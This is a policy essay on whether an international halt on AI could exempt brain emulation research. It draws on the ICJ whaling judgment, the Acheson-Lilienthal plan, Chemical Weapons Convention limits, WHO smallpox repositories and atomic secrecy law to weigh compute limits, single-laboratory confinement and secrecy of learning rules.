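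Computation can be counted, but the amount depends on the software's efficiency as well as on what happens to the emulation. Simulated time would be closer to the British rule. Officials could allow each emulation a fixed number of days of experience, excluding time switched off, and check the total from the laboratory's records. They would also have to add up the time of all its copies, because a laboratory could otherwise run a thousand copies for a day each, which is impossible with an embryo.

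A similar time limit on brain emulations would protect against the wrong danger. The 14-day rule exists because many people object to what happens to the embryo itself, and destroying the embryo on time satisfies the rule. A halt on AI would be meant to control what an emulation could do and what others could learn from it, and both might matter on its first day. The British system encourages scientists to publish their findings, since it permits embryo research for the sake of that knowledge, but a licence for an emulation project might have to restrict what the laboratory could publish.

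## Whaling for research: how a court judged a scientific exemption

In Britain, an independent regulator must license embryo research before it starts. The international whaling treaty instead lets each government license its own scientists to kill whales for research. Japan used this exemption for decades to hunt whales in the Antarctic despite a ban on commercial whaling. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) is the leading international ruling on whether a state was using a research exemption for something else. The court, the UN court for legal disputes between states, ruled against Japan without deciding what Japan's motives were.

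### The exemption and the ban

Governments created the whaling convention in 1946 to preserve enough whales for the industry to keep hunting them. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), can set catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a limit does not bind a state that objects in time. In 1982 the commission set the limit for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986 under pressure from the United States, according to the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014).

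Article VIII of the convention lets any member government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under a valid permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, including the zero catch limit. The government must report each permit and pass on scientific findings every year. It must also have the whales processed as far as practicable, so the researchers may sell the meat. Since 1979 governments have had to show proposed permits to the IWC's Scientific Committee, which can criticise a permit but not block it.

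The ban made this exemption far more valuable, because a research permit was now the only way for Japanese ships to keep whaling in the Antarctic. A halt on AI could likewise make an exemption for brain emulation far more valuable.

### JARPA II on paper and at sea

Japan began its first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, in the first season after it became bound by the ban. It killed more than 6,700 minke whales under the programme over 18 years. JARPA II, which had no end date, replaced JARPA in November 2005. Its four aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, study the structure of whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales.

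| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two seasons with a target of zero | None |

Japan attributed the low minke catches to a fire on its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. It had suspended the humpback hunt at the IWC chair's request, and its ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard. Australia argued that catches were low because people in Japan were buying less whale meat. The judges found that no single reason explained the shortfall, and noted that minke catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 before the sabotage Japan cited.

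### What the judges asked

Australia brought the case in May 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. Its evidence included statements by Japanese officials. In 1983 one official said that the government wanted whaling to continue "in some form or another". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat.

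The judges did not treat such statements as decisive. They reasoned that states often pursue several goals at once, and that research can be genuine even if officials also have other aims. But those aims cannot justify killing more whales than the research reasonably needs. Likewise, Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but could not kill extra whales to raise funds.

The court first asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and decided that it broadly did. The judges refused to define "scientific research", and rejected Australia's proposed definition because it described good research rather than what the treaty meant by the term. They then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They did not ask whether the aims were important or whether a better design was possible, but they expected Japan to explain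 its choices.

The judges considered seven kinds of evidence, starting with the decision to kill whales at all. They accepted that scientists cannot examine stomach contents or internal organs without killing the animal. But Japan could not produce a study of whether JARPA II could kill fewer whales and make more use of biopsies or satellite tags. One of the two documents it offered was a paper about the earlier programme that called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

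JARPA II's minke target was about twice that of JARPA's last years. Japan justified the increase by JARPA II's more ambitious aims, but the judges found that the two programmes' aims and methods overlapped considerably. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA. Japan said it wanted to avoid a gap in the data, but the judges thought the timing supported Australia's theory that Japan wanted to continue whaling without a pause.

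The most technical evidence was about how Japan had set its sample sizes. Nobody disputed its formula, but the result depended heavily on the researchers' inputs. To detect a change of −1.5% in the proportion of mature females that were pregnant, for example, they needed 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. To detect a change of −2% over six years, they needed 348 a year. Japan seldom explained such choices, which consistently led to a total of about 850 minke whales. For fin and humpback whales it used the 12-year period, but its target of 50 was still below the minimum of 131 that its own calculations required for one central question. Walløe, the expert called by Japan, said that its scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. He thought funding had influenced the numbers, though he did not object to that.

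Japan then weakened its case when it explained why it had caught so few whales. It said that smaller catches could give useful results if researchers took longer or accepted less precision, which made it harder to believe that it had needed its target of 850 minke whales. It also continued to justify that target by the need to study competition with fin and humpback whales, although it was catching hardly any of either.

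The last three factors were the time frame, the scientific output and cooperation with other researchers. The judges thought a timetable with intermediate targets would have suited research better than an open-ended programme. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's aims. It also had little evidence that it had cooperated with other institutions.

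On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. They found that JARPA II broke the ban whether or not it was commercial, because they read the ban as covering all whaling outside the research exemption except subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. They also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the rules for submitting its plans to the Scientific Committee.

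### The dissenting judges

Owada, one of the four who voted against the ruling, argued that the convention leaves the design of research to the government that grants the permit. He thought the court should presume the government was acting in good faith and let the Scientific Committee assess scientific merit. But the committee has no power to refuse a permit, so his approach would largely have left Japan to judge its own programme.

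In his dissenting opinion, Judge Yusuf (2014) objected that the reasonableness test appears nowhere in the convention and that scientists can disagree about a programme's design. He also found it "paradoxical" to accept that JARPA II was scientific research but deny that it was for purposes of research. But a programme can do some real science and still kill far more whales than the science needs.

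Yusuf's other main objection is stronger. The zero catch limit applies to killing "for commercial purposes", and the court never showed that JARPA II was commercial. Bennouna (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bennouna*, also thought it was not commercial, and accused the court of substituting itself for the convention's own bodies. The drafters of a halt on AI could prevent this dispute by stating that any training outside a carve-out falls under the general limits, whatever its purpose.

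### What Japan did next

The court's order applied only to JARPA II. The judges declined to add an order about future permits because the convention already required such permits to be for research. Japan did not hunt whales in the Antarctic the following season, but it drew up a revised programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. Völkerrechtsblog's *Owada and the whale* (2015) suggested that Owada's dissent helps explain why the ruling may not have convinced Japanese officials. An expert panel reviewed the new plan for the IWC and concluded that Japan had not demonstrated a need to kill whales. The panel had no power to stop the hunt, which resumed in December 2015. Two months earlier, Japan had withdrawn its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources, so Australia could not easily sue again.

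Japan eventually gave up the exemption by leaving the convention, after giving six months' notice. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW* dates the withdrawal to 30 June 2019 and states that Japan now hunts only in its own waters. Proto Thema's *Japanese whalers bring home 1st commercial catch in 31 years* (2019) reports on the first hunt that followed. According to the agency's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*, whalers caught 326 whales in 2025, including 60 fin whales, and may catch 412 in 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan puts each catch limit below 1% of the estimated stock. In 2024 the government's chief spokesman defended whaling as a source of food and part of Japan's culture, as ThePrint reported.

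The IWC's ban on commercial whaling remains in force for its members. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda and its allies failed to reopen the question at the commission's latest meeting.

Japan still studies Antarctic whales, but no longer kills them. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which held the JARPA II permits, counted 1,234 humpbacks from two ships in a recent survey. Such surveys make the earlier killing look less necessary, although they have narrower aims and cannot show what the whales have eaten. Scientists now get that kind of information from whales killed in the commercial hunt. The Fisheries Agency reports that scientists examined every sei, Bryde's and fin whale that whalers landed in 2025.

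### The same test for an emulation project

Suppose that a company applies for a carve-out to model mouse visual cortex. Its stated aim is to predict how neurons will respond to new videos. It has recordings amounting to 100 billion tokens, plans a model with 300 million parameters, and expects to go through the data ten times. At six FLOP per parameter per token, it needs:

6 × (3 × 10^8) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

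But the company asks for 9 × 10^23 FLOP, 500 times as much and just below the level that the draft agreement prohibits. An official could apply the court's seven factors as follows:

- **Need for the restricted method.** Large-scale training takes the place of killing whales. The company should have studied, before applying, whether a smaller model or an existing one with its shared layers frozen would do. If it wrote the study only after officials asked for one, that would count against it.
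- **Scale.** If the company's last project had much the same aim and used 2 × 10^21 FLOP, it would have to explain what had changed.
- **How it set the figure.** A model 50 times larger, trained on ten times as many passes through the data, would use exactly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The official should ask for evidence behind both numbers, such as small trial runs showing that accuracy is still improving. OmniMouse gained little from extra parameters, so this evidence might be hard to produce.
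- **Request against use.** If the company got good predictions with a tenth of the computation and still asked for the full amount the next year, its original estimate would look inflated. The official should also check whether it had made any new recordings that it used to justify the request.
- **Time frame.** A permit to train until the model is "accurate" has no natural end. The company should name the accuracy it wants and the dates on which it will report progress.
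- **Scientific output.** After two years there should be results about mouse vision. A new training method that works equally well on language models would not count.
- **Cooperation.** Neuroscientists elsewhere should be supplying recordings or testing the predictions. Their absence would be weaker evidence than in whaling, since a halt might itself restrict sharing the model.

The company would probably lose on the third factor alone, without anyone having to settle what counts as emulation or prove that the company secretly wanted to build a general AI. This is the test's main advantage over one based on the company's intent.

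However, the test compares a project only with its own stated aim. The company could rewrite its application to say it wanted to emulate a whole human brain, which could justify almost any amount of computation. The judges in the whaling case declined to assess the importance of Japan's aims, but officials enforcing a halt would have to decide which aims were acceptable. The test would also miss a small project that discovered how the cortex learns, since its computation might be reasonable for its stated aim.

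It also would not control what the company did with a model it had trained lawfully. Article VIII allowed Japan to sell the meat from research whales, and a similarly permissive exemption would let the company sell its model or use its methods elsewhere. The permit would need separate conditions on selling the model and on reusing the methods.

The whaling judgment also came far too late to serve as a model for enforcement. It came almost four years after Australia's application, when JARPA II had been running for more than eight years. At the rate assumed in the draft of the halt, 640 H100 chips could finish the company's training run in less than three weeks. Officials could assess the first three factors and the proposed time frame before the run, but evidence about use, output and cooperation would arrive only afterwards. A court could then order the company to delete the model, but its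 engineers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

Even a prompt ruling would bind only a state that accepted the court's authority. When Japan left the whaling convention, it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and caught fewer whales than JARPA II had planned to. A state that left an agreement to halt AI development would keep its chips, models and researchers, and would have no comparable reason to scale back.

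## Dangerous work confined to one or two laboratories: nerve agents and smallpox

The judges in the whaling case had to decide whether ships with valid permits were really doing research. Governments can avoid such questions by giving all the dangerous work to one laboratory and forbidding it everywhere else. Inspectors then need to find out only whether anyone else is doing the work, not why. American officials proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, and governments now use versions of it for nerve agents and the smallpox virus.

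### The plan for atomic energy

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to propose how the world might control them, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, a public power official, worked out the details. Their proposal was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

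The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because countries would keep competing for materials and plants with military value. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous operations. Countries could do everything else under licence, with light inspection.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining was therefore dangerous, even though it is an early step. Activities were safe if they could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever the operators intended. Medical research with radioactive tracers was the clearest case. The consultants were less sure about large power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which could not be used in a bomb until an added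 material was removed. They estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

The main advantage of this division was that it made cheating easier to see, because, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its output is for, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes.

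The consultants rejected a monopoly over all atomic work because they expected it to cause resentment and encourage deceit. They also expected new discoveries to change which work was considered dangerous, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research, even on explosives, and learn of such discoveries first. Its engineers would visit licensed power reactors mainly to give technical advice, and would learn more that way than formal inspectors could.

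The plan became President Truman's official policy, according to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, although Byrnes thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage and did not trust the Soviet Union. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations, adding a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first. The Soviets vetoed the plan, according to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, and tested their own bomb in 1949.

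The two sides never tested whether the technical division would work, because they disagreed about who had to give up power first. A joint emulation laboratory could fail for the same reason. Whichever country led in brain mapping would have to hand over its data and specialists before it could be sure its rivals had done so.

### One small factory for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries make small amounts of the chemicals in them, for instance to test gas masks and antidotes. Its strictest rules apply to the chemicals listed in Schedule 1, which include nerve and blister agents. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes these chemicals as having very few peaceful uses.

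The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a country to have at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, and to acquire at most one tonne a year. Production must take place mainly at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres or form part of a continuous production line, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres between them. The exceptions are for smaller quantities:

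| Place of production | Purpose | Limit per year | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | 1 tonne for the whole country | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

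The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each country one main site for producing nerve agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects these sites.

At least 180 days before a new small-scale facility opens, the government must send the OPCW its location, diagrams and a list of equipment. It must also agree on detailed inspection procedures with the OPCW. The first inspection checks the size of the vessels. After that, the government declares each year what the facility made and used, and what it expects to make the next year. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on visits and with readings from instruments installed at the site. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says it gets at least 24 hours' notice of a Schedule 1 inspection.

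At the main facility, inspectors mainly check that the declared quantities are correct and below one tonne. At the 10 kg facilities, they must also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any. The limits on vessel size make the main site easier to inspect, because equipment that small could not quickly produce a Cold War stockpile of tens of thousands of tonnes. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people, but the limits are meant to prevent large-scale chemical warfare, and they work because a batch of a chemical cannot be copied.

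Most of the problems are outside the declared sites. Three countries submitted their 2026 plans late, according to OPCW (2026), but an undeclared site is much more serious. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that 19 issues with its declaration were still unresolved at the end of 2024. In March 2026 the Security Council heard that Syria might have been obliged to declare at least two places the OPCW had visited in 2025. Conflict in the region had put further visits on hold, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

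The list of chemicals has also changed slowly. Governments first amended it in 2019, when the treaty had been in force for 22 years. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) explains. A list of dangerous emulation methods would probably need changing much more often.

### Two freezers for smallpox

In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus infected and killed a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Most laboratories that still had the virus then destroyed it or gave it up. Since the 1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) has allowed only two laboratories to keep it. One is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was a research institute in Moscow until 1994, when the Russian collection moved to VECTOR, a state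 laboratory near Novosibirsk.

An international committee oversees all research with live smallpox virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* says the committee's members come from every WHO region and that outside scientists advise them. The two laboratories propose experiments, and a scientific subcommittee decides whether to approve them. The live-virus projects it approved for 2013–14 all extended existing work, according to a WHO report on the committee's 2014 meeting. The research must benefit public health, and *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) adds that WHO's member states must have access to the resulting medical products. The committee also tries to limit use of the virus, and in 2024 it recommended using as little as possible to develop diagnostic tests, according to WHO's *Progress reports*.

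Independent experts are supposed to inspect both laboratories every two years, usually after the annual shutdown and decontamination, when they can enter rooms that are hard to reach while scientists are handling live virus. WHO publishes their reports with sensitive details removed. Despite the two-year schedule, WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of the gap.

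The United States left the WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). WHO inspectors still visited the CDC three months later and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). This is encouraging because it shows that technical cooperation can survive a political break, but the inspections now depend on American goodwill.

The arrangement was meant to be temporary. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, recommended destroying the remaining virus in June 1999, but in 1999 it postponed this until 2002 at the latest. Its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) then authorised "further, temporary" retention. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) recounts that the Assembly asked in 2007 for a major review of the research and reaffirmed its earlier decisions in 2011. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for more research, with another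 review planned for 2029 or sooner.

The delays had scientific reasons. Regulators approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2018 and another, NIOCH-14, in 2022, and the committee wants more drugs in case the virus becomes resistant. But the history suggests that a deadline does little to stop work if the people who benefit from it can keep finding good reasons to continue.

Confining the virus also depended on laboratories knowing what they had. In July 2014, staff preparing to move a laboratory at the National Institutes of Health near Washington found by chance six vials labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus, in a storage room. The vials probably dated from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them, so a third, unapproved collection had existed for decades and been forgotten.

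Information about the smallpox virus is even harder to confine than the virus itself. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reports that WHO's advisers once proposed letting other laboratories hold fragments of up to 20% of its genome. In 2021 WHO's advisory committee noted that scientists in one country had built the COVID-19 virus from its published genetic sequence before the country had a reported case. WHO's account of the meeting presents this as a benefit for developing tests and vaccines, but the same techniques could weaken a system based on guarding stored samples.

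### One laboratory for human emulation

If governments allowed only one international laboratory to scan whole human brains and run emulations, inspectors could keep a register of every donated brain and count every copy of an emulation. Working inside the building, they could enforce the limits on copying and editing. The field is small enough that they could also record who joined the project and where they went afterwards. One office would review all publications, models and data before they left the laboratory. Inspectors would still have to monitor the computers, but only at one site.

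Outside the laboratory, any attempt to scan a whole human brain would be illegal, a rule as simple as the one for uranium mines. Such a scan would also be hard to hide with present microscopes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes. A mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years, or eight microscopes for ten years, which a single large institute could manage.

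These costs might lead governments to share one laboratory even without a halt, but they could fall quickly as expansion microscopy improves. A rule that relied on a human scan being too large to hide would then have to change. Lilienthal's consultants similarly expected the line between safe and dangerous atomic work to move.

### Would the laboratory leak?

The 2026 forum post that calls emulation research harmful argues that a sealed project of this kind is implausible. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and will probably be able to do so long before it finishes the whole brain. Its methods and tools can then spread as people change jobs. Outsiders can also learn that a method is worth trying just from hearing that it works.

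According to the post, AI safety research faces a similar difficulty. Useful findings tend to reach the developers of more capable AI, while a group isolated enough to keep them secret is probably too small to solve the problem. A human emulation would need experts in microscopy, cell biology, computing and many other subjects, so the laboratory could not be small. Other people would also want its results. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million that hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm", and Astera Neuro, which has similar plans and funding.

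Nuclear history partly supports this objection. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company owned jointly by three European countries. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its bomb programme. International ownership and security rules did not stop him. But Pakistan needed a large plant, imported parts and years of work before the designs were of any use.

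Stolen scanning methods would similarly be of little use, since a thief would still need thousands of microscopes. A stolen learning rule would be far more useful, because someone might be able to test it on a small cluster of chips. A halt would make it illegal for companies such as Flourish to use the rule for AI, which is an advantage over the situation the post describes, but the companies would still know the rule. Confinement therefore works better for the expensive parts of emulation than for a learning rule, the discovery critics fear most.

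The post also raises the risk that the project might stop partway, with useful partial emulations but no complete human one. Governments could require the laboratory to destroy its models if it missed certain targets. The smallpox deadlines suggest governments would extend the project instead, especially if it had produced medical treatments. A stricter treaty could make destruction automatic unless nearly every member voted for an extension. Even then, the staff would leave with what they had learned, and destroying a working human emulation might mean killing a person.

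### Who would control it

A joint laboratory would also concentrate power. Lilienthal's consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries so that no host could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The same approach would not work for emulations, because every additional site would be another place to steal a complete copy. At the top of the range Schons gives, a human brain model would have about 10^15 parameters. At two bytes each, that is 2,000 terabytes, which would fit on a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives that a host government could carry away in a van.

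The thief would still need at least 10,000 high-end chips to run the emulation at natural speed, but a government might well have them. Splitting the encryption keys among several countries would protect stored copies, but it would protect a running emulation less, because the computers have to decrypt the parameters to use them.

Keeping emulations frozen, without the rule that lets them learn, would be the closest equivalent to denaturing nuclear fuel, since it would make a stolen copy less useful. But anyone who found the learning rule could add it, and many copies of a frozen emulation could still do short tasks.

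The two laboratories that store smallpox virus are in countries that were Cold War rivals. A similar arrangement for emulation might put one laboratory in the United States and another in China. Both governments would probably accept this more readily than a single laboratory on the other's territory. But the two laboratories might start to compete, and Lilienthal's consultants wanted above all to remove rivalry.

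Supporters of a joint laboratory for AI have tried to answer some of these objections. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would have strong security and share its benefits fairly among its members. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether governments would agree to this, and the 1946 plan failed because governments did not agree. Sharing the benefits also does not settle who decides what the laboratory builds.

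Scher and colleagues reject a joint AI project for a different reason. They argue that an international body would not know how to give advanced AI human values, because nobody does. This objection is weaker against a faithful human emulation, which would start with the values of the person it copied, but it applies fully to the faulty and partly trained versions that the laboratory would make first.

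Scientists and patients elsewhere would need access too. A 2023 WHO report notes that smallpox countermeasures were not shared fairly during the mpox outbreak, although the rules on smallpox research promise access to them. An emulation laboratory could let outside researchers submit experiments and receive the results, as large observatories do. Its review office would then have to check every result for information that could help AI developers, and wider access would create more opportunities for leaks.

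### What could stay outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets ordinary laboratories make the smallest quantities, and a rule for human brain tissue could make a similar exception. Surgeons already remove pieces of brain to treat epilepsy and tumours, and sending every sample abroad for research would make little sense. A laboratory may make under 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year without inspection, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a country's one-tonne limit. The memo uses a figure of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres for a human brain, so the same fraction would be 120 cubic millimetres, over a hundred times the size of the largest detailed map of human cortex so far.

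A limit on volume would stop a laboratory from assembling a whole brain if officials added up its samples. But it might not stop the laboratory from discovering the learning rule, because the cortex has a similar structure throughout and a small piece could be enough to study how it learns. A volume limit may therefore work less well for brain tissue than for nerve agent, which is much less dangerous in small amounts than by the tonne.

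| Work | Could one laboratory hold all of it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning whole human brains | Yes, at present | Needs thousands of microscopes |
| Running human emulations | Yes, at present | Needs at least 10,000 high-end chips at natural speed |
| Mapping small human samples | No | Hospitals and universities already do it |
| Mapping animal brains | No | Many laboratories do it, and some maps are public |
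| Studying how the cortex learns | No | Mice and small computers may be enough |

Animal research would be the hardest part of brain emulation research to confine to one or two laboratories. Schons complains that emulation research is slow because it is scattered across academic laboratories that work separately, and this would also make it difficult to move to one site. A treaty also could not recall the fly connectomes that are already public.

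Mapping a mouse brain might count as dangerous, though, by the test that Lilienthal's consultants used. It helps solve one of the main problems of emulating a human, as uranium mining helps solve one of the main problems of making a bomb. The consultants could propose a monopoly on mining because useful deposits of uranium were in relatively few places. Mice are in every university with a biology department, so governments would have to license brain mapping wherever it is done, or leave it alone and try to control what researchers do with the findings.

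## Keeping discoveries about the brain's learning rules secret

In June 2026 investors put $500 million into Flourish, a company that plans to study the brain's wiring and build AI from what it learns. About a fifth of the money came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which summarises a *Wired* report. Chowdhry's *Flourish* describes the company's goal as discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

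Flourish's neuroscience laboratory will use electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex, as an emulation project might. But Flourish wants to use the findings to develop new AI algorithms and architectures, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. The two kinds of work also share some people. Catalio Capital, a Flourish investor, lists Joshua Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University as a co-founder of both Flourish and the Open Connectome Project.

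Flourish could defend part of its work under the draft agreement. Article VIII restricts methods that dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI. Flourish hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten, and a model that merely runs on less electricity might not fall under that restriction. But Flourish is also developing a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training and a model that learns continuously, which would be much harder to defend.

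A halt could forbid Flourish from using its discoveries. But a university laboratory studying memory might make the same discoveries and publish them for anyone to use. The draft agreement bans sharing prohibited research to prevent this, so officials would need to know which findings to keep secret and whether secrecy would work.

### Which findings an AI developer could use

Byrnes argued that a map of the cortex mostly shows what an animal has learned, while AI developers would want the rule by which it learned. A learning rule can be very short. The best-known one, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active:

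Δw = η · x · y

Here x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, and η sets how quickly the strength changes. A rule like this is short enough to write on a postcard, unlike the parameters of a human brain model.

Hebb's rule is decades old and far too simple to train a modern AI system by itself. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, lists newer discoveries that machine-learning researchers should know about. One is behavioural timescale plasticity, which neuroscientists found in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A single burst of activity in a neuron can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds before or after it, so an animal can remember a place after passing through it once, whereas AI training usually needs many small corrections. The survey presents such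 discoveries as ideas to test and does not show that they would make a large AI system cheaper to train.

The circuits for drives and social instincts are at the other extreme, and Byrnes thinks understanding them would help safety researchers. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years on mapping the whole brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in unusually cooperative colonies). Comparing them should show which reward circuits mammals share and which vary with their social lives.

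Marblestone and Payne hope these circuits will help engineers design better motives for AI. Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which the proposal compares to teaching a sociopath to seem cooperative. The brain has several reward systems that compete with and restrain one another, and nobody has fully mapped them in any mammal.

The proposal would be hard to fit into a halt, though, because it promises open maps of whole brains, including the cortex. The project would release a viewer in its third year that any AI laboratory could use, and hold a workshop in its fifth year on possible spin-offs, including brain-inspired computing. Marblestone and Payne also expect the brain's wiring to help engineers design energy-efficient chips, but Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient AI chips.

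Findings about reward circuits are not obviously safe to publish either. Reinforcement learning is now one of the main ways to train AI, and *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* credits neuroscience and psychology with its foundations. Byrnes would reply that the brain has to calculate a reward before it can learn from one. The hypothalamus and brainstem help calculate the reward by responding to things like hunger or company. The learning rule includes how the reward then changes synapses. A publication policy could distinguish between calculating a reward and learning from it, but a single study of dopamine neurons might easily cover both.

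### What neuroscience has given AI

Researchers disagree about how much AI developers have gained from neuroscience. *The brain as a blueprint* credits neuroscience with much of deep learning's progress. *A critique of pure learning* notes that the structure of the visual cortex inspired the convolutional networks used for images, and argues that AI will need more such ideas because people want machines with very human abilities.

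In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a published conversation, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that findings about the brain are hard to turn into algorithms and that doing so often brings only marginal gains. In his view, AI researchers mainly get ideas from the brain about what to attempt, then use mathematics and engineering to work out how.

An analysis of citations between the two fields supports him. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte reports that much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, and that the way recent AI works draws surprisingly little on neuroscience. A commentary listed under The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* replies that citations may miss ideas carried by people who move between the fields. The objection is fair, and the founders of Flourish are examples of such people.

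The useful ideas seem to have been broad and to have taken a long time to matter. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published their work on vision in cats in 1962, but convolutional networks took over computer vision only about fifty years later. No official reading the 1962 paper could have known that it would help to start an industry. If Zhou is right that AI researchers benefit most from a general direction, removing the technical details from a paper would leave the most useful part in it.

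The same record is also somewhat reassuring, because most published brain research has done nothing for AI, and turning a finding into an algorithm takes a lot of work. Flourish is raising hundreds of millions of dollars to do that work. It could therefore be more useful for a halt to restrict this work than to restrict brain research itself. That may stop being enough if AI systems become good at this work, since they could quickly try thousands of published findings.

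### Atomic secrets

The broadest precedent for secrecy is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all data about the manufacture of atomic weapons or the production of their fuel "Restricted Data" unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it. Scher and colleagues cite the Act as a precedent for Article VIII and point out that private citizens can create Restricted Data, even by accident.

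The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist without access to secret documents, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources. In March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing his article. In September a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

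The order delayed publication by several months, but the world learned from the lawsuit that Morland was roughly right. Because the government dropped the case, the Supreme Court never decided whether "born secret" rules violate the constitutional right to free speech. The failure to keep the secret did less damage than it might have, because anyone who read the article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb.

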